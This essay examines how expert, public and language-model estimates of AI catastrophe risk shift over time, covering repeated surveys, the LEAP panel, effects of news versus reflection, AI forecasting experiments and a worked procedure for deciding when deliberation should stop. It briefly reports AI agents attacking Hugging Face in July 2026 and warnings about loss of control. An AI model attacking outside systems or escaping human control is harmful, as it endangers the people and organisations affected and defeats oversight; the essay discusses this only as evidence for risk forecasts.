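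Even a large change in these figures would not show that any individual had changed their mind, because each survey drew a new sample. In 2023, researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia gave a median risk of 10%, while those who did them in Europe or North America gave 5%. If everyone in the Asian group said 10% and everyone else said 5%, an increase in the Asian group's share of respondents from 45% to 55% would raise the overall median from 5% to 10% without anyone changing their estimate.

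The sample has changed over time. AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The response rate then fell from 15% to 10%. New people have also joined the field, and someone who entered it because of ChatGPT may differ from someone who joined in 2010.

A stable median, like the 5% of 2022 and 2023, can hide individual changes just as well.

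The series is still useful for checking claims about the whole field. In 2016, when few outsiders were discussing the subject, ordinary AI researchers saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Sandle writes that a newer survey suggests unease about the pace of AI development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but the 2016 result suggests concern already extended beyond that group.

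### The same researchers three years later

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They did so in late 2019. Eighty-four people replied, and the researchers could match the answers of 49 of them with their earlier ones.

These 49 people had moved their forecasts later. In 2016 their combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2062, and in 2019 the date was 2076. A new sample of researchers gave 2060 for a slightly easier milestone, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the full 2016 sample. Comparing only the two full samples would therefore have missed the change among the 49.

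The 14-year shift may have been due to chance, since it was not statistically significant in a sample of 49 people. Those who replied were less likely to have studied in Asia than those who didn't reply (14% compared with 29%). This difference can't have created the shift, because the same people answered both times, but the researchers who didn't reply may have changed their estimates differently.

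If the shift was real, time does not always make people expect powerful AI sooner. Over the same period, researchers became more optimistic about several nearer goals. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034. Someone can be impressed by a new language model and still conclude, after more thought, that the last few human abilities will be very hard to match.

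The matched forecasts are about dates. Zhang and colleagues combined returning and new respondents for the question on the long-run effects of human-level AI, and the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The median in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The new respondents were given a different definition of human-level AI, so this may not have been a real dip. The difference does show how far a median can move between groups of researchers without any obvious event to explain it.

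### A panel of experts

In June 2025, FRI began a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028 with roughly monthly surveys. Its members are more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

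FRI can track changes in a person's answers only on questions that it repeats, and most LEAP surveys have introduced a new subject. The first three covered AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption by society, and later ones covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines. LEAP is therefore a broad record of what experts expect, but it provides less evidence about whether they change their minds on any one subject. Its early surveys were also mainly about what AI would be able to do.

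The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did ask about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave one estimate for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another for a world where AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their medians were as follows.

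| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are a baseline for later surveys. FRI's 2022 tournament used a similar definition, and its AI domain experts put the risk by 2100 at 12%. But they were different people, and FRI did not ask them to assume any particular speed of progress.

Forecasters thought AI was much more likely to cause a smaller disaster than extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

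### A dispute over what LEAP measured

An expert needs a probability of rapid progress to combine the table's two rows into an overall risk. LEAP's first report seemed to provide one, stating that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

FRI had instead asked participants to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. They also objected that a scenario can match reality better than the others without fully coming true.

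Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, because they are impressed by what AI can do. Her predicted share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%.

That is close to the average answer of 23%, although her probability is less than half as large. FRI accepted the criticism and rewrote the report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

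The same problem would affect any measured update. If this panel member later raised her answer to 30%, she might have come to expect faster progress, or she might just think her colleagues had become easier to impress.

### Separating news from reflection

Anyone whose estimate of AI risk rose in 2025 and 2026 could cite AI's rapid progress over those two years, but news should change an estimate only to the extent that it is surprising. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics without help. Less than three years later, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They may have given it more help than the survey question allowed, but a researcher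 who had expected to wait until 2050 still had much more reason to change her estimate than one who had expected this by 2026.

Survey organisers could separate the effects of news and reflection by asking for forecasts of specific AI achievements as well as the risk of catastrophe. If news drives changes in risk estimates, the people most surprised by events should change their estimates most. If reflection drives them, the changes should depend more on how much time each person spent thinking.

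*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expected dates for human-level AI had moved closer in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Someone who follows these forecasts might come to think rapid progress is more likely without changing their view of how dangerous it would be. LEAP's two scenarios also make it possible to check for this.

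Suppose an expert starts with a 30% chance of slow progress, 45% of moderate and 25% of rapid. She accepts LEAP's median risks of 2% and 10% by 2100 for slow and rapid progress, and puts the risk at 5% if progress is moderate. Her overall estimate is

0.30 × 2% + 0.45 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.35%.

After a year of impressive new systems, she changes the three chances to 10%, 40% and 50%. That alone raises her estimate to 7.2%. If she also decides that rapid progress would carry a 14% risk, her estimate becomes 9.2%.

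How much of the rise is due to faster progress, and how much to her new view of the danger, depends on which change is counted first. If faster progress is counted first, it adds 1.85 points and her new view of the danger adds 2. If her view of the danger is counted first, it adds 1 point and faster progress adds 2.85. Averaging the two orders gives about 2.4 points for speed and 1.5 for danger. An organiser should report the range or the average, because neither order is the correct one.

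Even if she became certain of rapid progress, her original views would raise her estimate only to 10%. If she now says 20%, she must have changed her mind about how dangerous such AI would be.

That change could still have come from either news or reflection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was evidence about how AI systems behave as well as what they can do. An organiser can help separate the effects of news and reflection by asking people in advance how they would respond to such an event, as FRI did in its adversarial collaboration. Suppose a panel member at 8% says in January that an attack of this kind would raise her estimate to 12%. If she is at 15% in October, the attack accounts for about four of the seven points by her own forecast. The other three may come from further thought or other news, or she may have misjudged how a real attack would affect her.

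Some of the news in September 2026 was other people's opinions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and the L.A. Times reports that the debate caught the attention of many non-experts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano may have reached this view through long reflection, but for a reader it is news of what an expert thinks.

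Such testimony gives a skewed picture of how experts are changing their minds. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies that autumn. SMARTmania reports that the organisers approached people through their own contacts and that those who agreed mainly had something to say. A researcher who thought hard about the same events and became slightly less worried would have had less reason to take part and would have been less newsworthy.

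The timing of a survey can help isolate the effect of an event. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. In that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked how likely the US, the UK or the EU was to restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert had said 50%. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it might well have changed people's answers. If FRI had asked a random half of the panel to answer a week later, the difference between the halves would have shown the immediate effect. That comparison would have missed any change that took people months to think through.

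FRI could measure the effect of reflection in a similar way, by asking a random half of its experts to spend two hours reviewing their earlier reasons before they answer. The effect would need to be fairly large for the panel to detect it. If individual changes typically vary by 10 percentage points, a panel with 150 experts in each half could easily miss an effect much smaller than three points.

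## Deciding when further reflection has stopped helping

An expert who spends two more hours on her reasons may improve her estimate, but eventually more time will add nothing. Nobody can identify that point by checking her estimate against the outcome, which is decades away or may never come. Organisers have to rely on indirect signs and on how longer deliberation affects the accuracy of people or machines on questions with known answers.

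### Signs that a group has stopped learning

The most visible sign that reflection has stopped helping is that people stop turning up, as half the experts did during FRI's four-month tournament. Those who stay may still be talking, so it is better to count new arguments than messages. If a group's first four weekly sessions produce 14, 6, 2 and 0 new arguments, a fifth will probably repeat old ones unless someone brings new material.

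Adding people has diminishing returns too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which the combined judgements of four people were no better than those of two or three. The pairs were also too sure of themselves, and would have been significantly more accurate if they had deferred to other people's estimates.

Discussion often raises confidence without improving accuracy. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, found in three studies that people became more overconfident after talking to others, most likely because they had to justify their choices. Koriat (2015) found that discussion in pairs strengthens whichever answer most people already favour. That helps when the popular answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, and nobody knows which applies to AI catastrophe.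 An organiser can at least track the ranges people give. If a member's estimate stays near 5% but their range narrows from 1–15% in the first week to 4–6% in the eighth, they should be able to explain what ruled out 12%.

Talking mainly to like-minded people makes this worse. In one of four studies by Minson (2011), long-term dance partners estimated the scores their performances would receive. Both partners tended to guess too high, and working together did not make them more accurate. In another of the studies, people gained more accuracy by asking what their partner's estimate was based on than by explaining their own, which suggests a partial remedy.

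A formula in Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, shows how quickly shared reading can make a group redundant. Suppose each person's error has two parts, one from evidence everybody has seen (with weight s) and one from evidence only that person has seen (with weight 1 − s). If the two parts vary equally and are independent, the correlation between two people's errors is

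s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

When s is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5, and ten people count as about 1.8 independent ones under the earlier correction for people who influence each other. When s is 0.8, the correlation rises to 0.94, and the ten count as barely more than one. If someone's ten advisers all read the same blogs, an eleventh who reads them too is unlikely to add much.

People who forecast extinction cannot learn from their mistakes as election forecasters can. Even if they could get feedback, it might help less than one would hope. When Minson told pairs how accurate they had been, they neither listened to each other more nor improved. A single outcome is also weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by AI systems to forecast 30 events and found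 that attempts with a clear mistake picked the right outcome about as often as the rest.

Evidence goes out of date while a group deliberates. The tournament's estimates, for example, predate ChatGPT. A group can check for this by writing down its main factual assumptions at the start and rereading them every few weeks. If one is no longer true, further discussion of the old briefing wastes time.

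### When a language model reasons for longer

Many language models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A researcher can ask the same question at different settings, and the model won't remember its earlier answer as a person would. If the model has no web access, it also receives no news or outside arguments between settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of more thought on the same evidence.

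Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, made this comparison in November 2026 with 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered the 2023 researcher survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and gave a 90% interval around its estimate. It did this five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median estimate was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

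More reasoning barely moved the estimates, and the small differences between settings could have been due to chance. But it widened the intervals, mostly by raising the upper bound, which was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. Perhaps longer reasoning turned up more ways for things to go badly without making any of them seem likely.

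A wider interval isn't necessarily a better one. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions with known answers, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. More reasoning widened the intervals here too, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. Hobor and colleagues could correct this by widening the intervals until enough of them contained the right answer. No one can do that for estimates of AI catastrophe, because there are no known answers to check them against.

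Some models did benefit from more reasoning, up to a point. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at the low setting to 39% at medium, and then only to 37% at high. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at the low setting because it used its whole allowance on reasoning before writing a reply. Reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), turning on reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one dataset from 66.9% to 62.4%, and with the largest reasoning budget its accuracy was 62.2%.

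The 241 models should count as fewer than 241 independent judges because they learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys of experts. Their developers then trained them further in how to respond. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Li, Tao and colleagues cite research which found that models from different companies share errors at rates above 60%. A correlation of 0.6 between models would make all 241 together less informative than two independent ones, though a shared-error rate of 60% is not the same as a correlation of 0.6. Kauk makes the same point about independence and adds that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Someone who consults five chatbots and gets "about 10%" from each has probably learned no more than they would have from one.

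### Longer research on questions that resolve

Chai and colleagues built a forecasting system that searches the web in stages and records a probability after each one. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On 229 questions from a benchmark called ForecastBench, the main version of the system improved its score from 0.200 at the first recorded stage to 0.160 at the last. It also improved on two other sets of questions, but on all three sets its score changed little over the final quarter of the research. Its confidence ended higher than it started on every set, but rising confidence was a poor indicator of improvement. A second version became more confident on ForecastBench, from 69.8% to 74.9%, while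 its score got slightly worse, from 0.176 to 0.183.

These are averages, and a late discovery can still matter in individual cases. The main version first gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, based on a reported high of $189.33. It lowered the estimate to 45% after accounting for the fact that only prices after the question's creation counted. The price did not reach $188 in that period. The mistake came from misreading the question, which is a good reason for a human group to agree on definitions before spending weeks on the answer.

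### Models that deliberate with one another

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after seeing each other's reasoning. Groups of three models forecast 202 events that had happened after the models' training and whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Each model then read the group's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again.

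Deliberation improved accuracy when the three models came from different companies. When all three had the same background information, the log loss (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the group gave to what happened) fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which is like raising the typical probability given to the truth from 60.6% to 61.8%. When they had different information, the gain was about as large but could more easily have been due to chance. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after deliberating, though this too could have been due to chance.

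The evidence for the improvement is not strong. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests, and the successful one had a p-value of 0.017. A standard correction for running four tests would have required 0.0125 or lower.

A later experiment strengthens the case that diversity matters. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the method of the Buenos Aires experiment to three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged 100 papers submitted to a conference, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all three tasks, the answers they agreed on after a short discussion were more accurate than the average of their separate answers. Three copies of the same model, tested on the first two tasks, did not become more accurate through discussion.

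On each task, however, one model working alone beat the group. Google's model did so on the disks and the football, and Anthropic's did so on the papers. A group of different models is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model to trust, as is the case with AI catastrophe.

The World Cup also shows that forecasts based on old evidence can still be accurate. The models' training data ended about a year or more before the tournament, yet the group's forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on a betting market. The favourites won 35 of the 44 times, and the strength of football teams changes slowly, whereas AI has been changing much faster.

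Copies of one model can improve each other's forecasts if they start with different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues gave three copies some shared documents and others that only one copy received, then had them forecast 375 events. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.206 before any exchange, 0.178 after they exchanged forecasts and reasons, and 0.196 after another round. When they exchanged forecasts without reasons, the score was 0.211, so the benefit came from the reasons.

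The last round may not have done any harm. The researchers ran the single-exchange version three times, and its score averaged 0.189 and varied by about 0.009 between runs, so 0.196 is within that variation. But the last round didn't help either. After one exchange, the copies had probably shared most of what only one of them knew, and could do little more than agree with each other. People have more to say than three copies of a model with a handful of documents, but an organiser could also give each member of a group something different to read.

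### A procedure for stopping

These results suggest that a group should plan how it will stop, because its own sense of progress is unreliable. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write down a provisional estimate, with a range.
2. List what would change the estimate, and by how much.
3. Set a date for reviewing it.
4. Stop when the next step on the list is expected to improve the decision by less than the delay would cost.

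Chai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that if each stage of research adds less than the one before and every stage uses resources, there is a best point to stop, and a system that learns from its results will converge on it. Intuitively, once the next stage isn't worth the resources it takes, no later stage will be either. The result depends on diminishing returns, so a group that thinks a major discovery could come late should look more than one stage ahead.

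Suppose a committee has to recommend for or against the civil servant's precaution by 30 November. The precaution costs 3 and the catastrophe would cost 50, so the break-even estimate is 6%. At the start of September, the committee's estimate is 8%, with a range of 2% to 20%. The range includes 6%, so deliberation might change the recommendation. Each month of delay costs 0.2, which covers the members' time and the extra risk of acting late. The committee finds three steps that might change its estimate.

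| Month | Next step | Estimate before | Possible estimates after | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Question engineers about shutting down AI systems | 8% | 3% or 13%, equally likely | 0.75 |
| October | Exchange written arguments with critics | 13% | 4% (chance 1/4) or 16% (chance 3/4) | 0.25 |
| November | Wait for a technical report | 16% | 10% or 22%, equally likely | 0 |

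The September hearing has an even chance of lowering the committee's estimate to 3%. The committee would then drop the precaution and expect to lose 1.5 instead of paying 3, so the hearing saves 0.75 on average, well above its cost of 0.2. If the engineers are not reassuring, the estimate rises to 13%, and the exchange with critics is only just worth having because it would save 0.25 on average. If the critics then fail to persuade the committee, the estimate ends October at 16%.

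The technical report could move the estimate by six points, more than either the hearing or the exchange did. But the committee would recommend the precaution at either 10% or 22%, so the report would not change its decision, and the committee should stop deliberating a month early.

Looking two steps ahead doesn't change this, even if the committee could get an extension. Suppose that after a reassuring report, one more hearing might move the estimate from 10% to either 4% or 16%, with equal probability. The chance of ending at 4% is 1/4, for an expected saving of 0.25. That is less than the 0.3 the committee would pay on average: 0.2 for the first month, plus another 0.2 half the time for the second.

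It should still set a review for the following May, or sooner if an event on its list occurs. The report that was useless for the recommendation may matter a lot in deciding whether to extend or cancel the precaution.

### When the date slips or nobody uses the estimate

Suppose the September hearing never takes place because a witness cancels, then there is an election, then a new model comes out and members want to read about it first. At the start of each month, the committee repeats its calculation and finds that the hearing's expected benefit of 0.75 still exceeds the 0.2 lost by waiting another month. After four months it has lost 0.8 by waiting, more than the hearing was ever expected to save, but the calculation still favors waiting.

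The calculation is wrong because it treats the hearing as certain. If only about one planned hearing in four takes place, another month of waiting is worth about 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19, which is less than 0.2. A committee that has already postponed several times should estimate that chance from its own record. It should also agree at the outset that if the deadline arrives first, it will act on whatever estimate it has, which at 8% means recommending the precaution.

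The procedure also fails when the estimate won't affect what the committee does. Members may have promised their party to support the precaution, or the minister may have already decided. In that case no step on the list is worth taking, however much it would change the estimate. One test is to ask members, before the first session, to sign a statement that they will recommend the precaution if the estimate is above 6% and oppose it if the estimate is below. If they refuse, they should work out what would decide the matter for them and deliberate about that instead.

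### Whether years of reflection would be different

People who have spent a decade on AI risk may object that none of these exercises gave anyone time to understand it. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours, and a language model finishes reasoning far sooner. The returns to reflection could diminish over two months and still pick up later, when someone learns a new field or notices that a long-held assumption is wrong. The objection is fair, because the exercises show how estimates change over weeks and provide little evidence about changes that take five years.

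The evidence on longer periods of reflection is limited and mixed. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates than those who hadn't, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate in about a year. Researchers who answered the same survey in 2016 and 2019 moved their forecasts for human-level machines later, if they changed them at all. In all these cases, people were also exposed to news about AI, which may account for some of the differences. The best hint of a delayed effect is that some researchers interviewed by Vael Gates reported no change of mind at the time but later reported a lasting effect.

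A better test would be to follow people for years after a randomised exercise. If slow reflection matters, the gap in estimates between those who deliberated and those who didn't should keep growing after the sessions end. If the gap shrinks, the sessions probably had only a temporary influence.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't support putting off a decision that is due in November. Someone who expects years of thought to raise her estimate should raise it somewhat today, by the martingale property. If she can't say which way it would move, she can act on her provisional estimate and keep thinking. After it reports, the committee could ask its members the same question every autumn, which would take almost no effort and would eventually supply some of the missing evidence.
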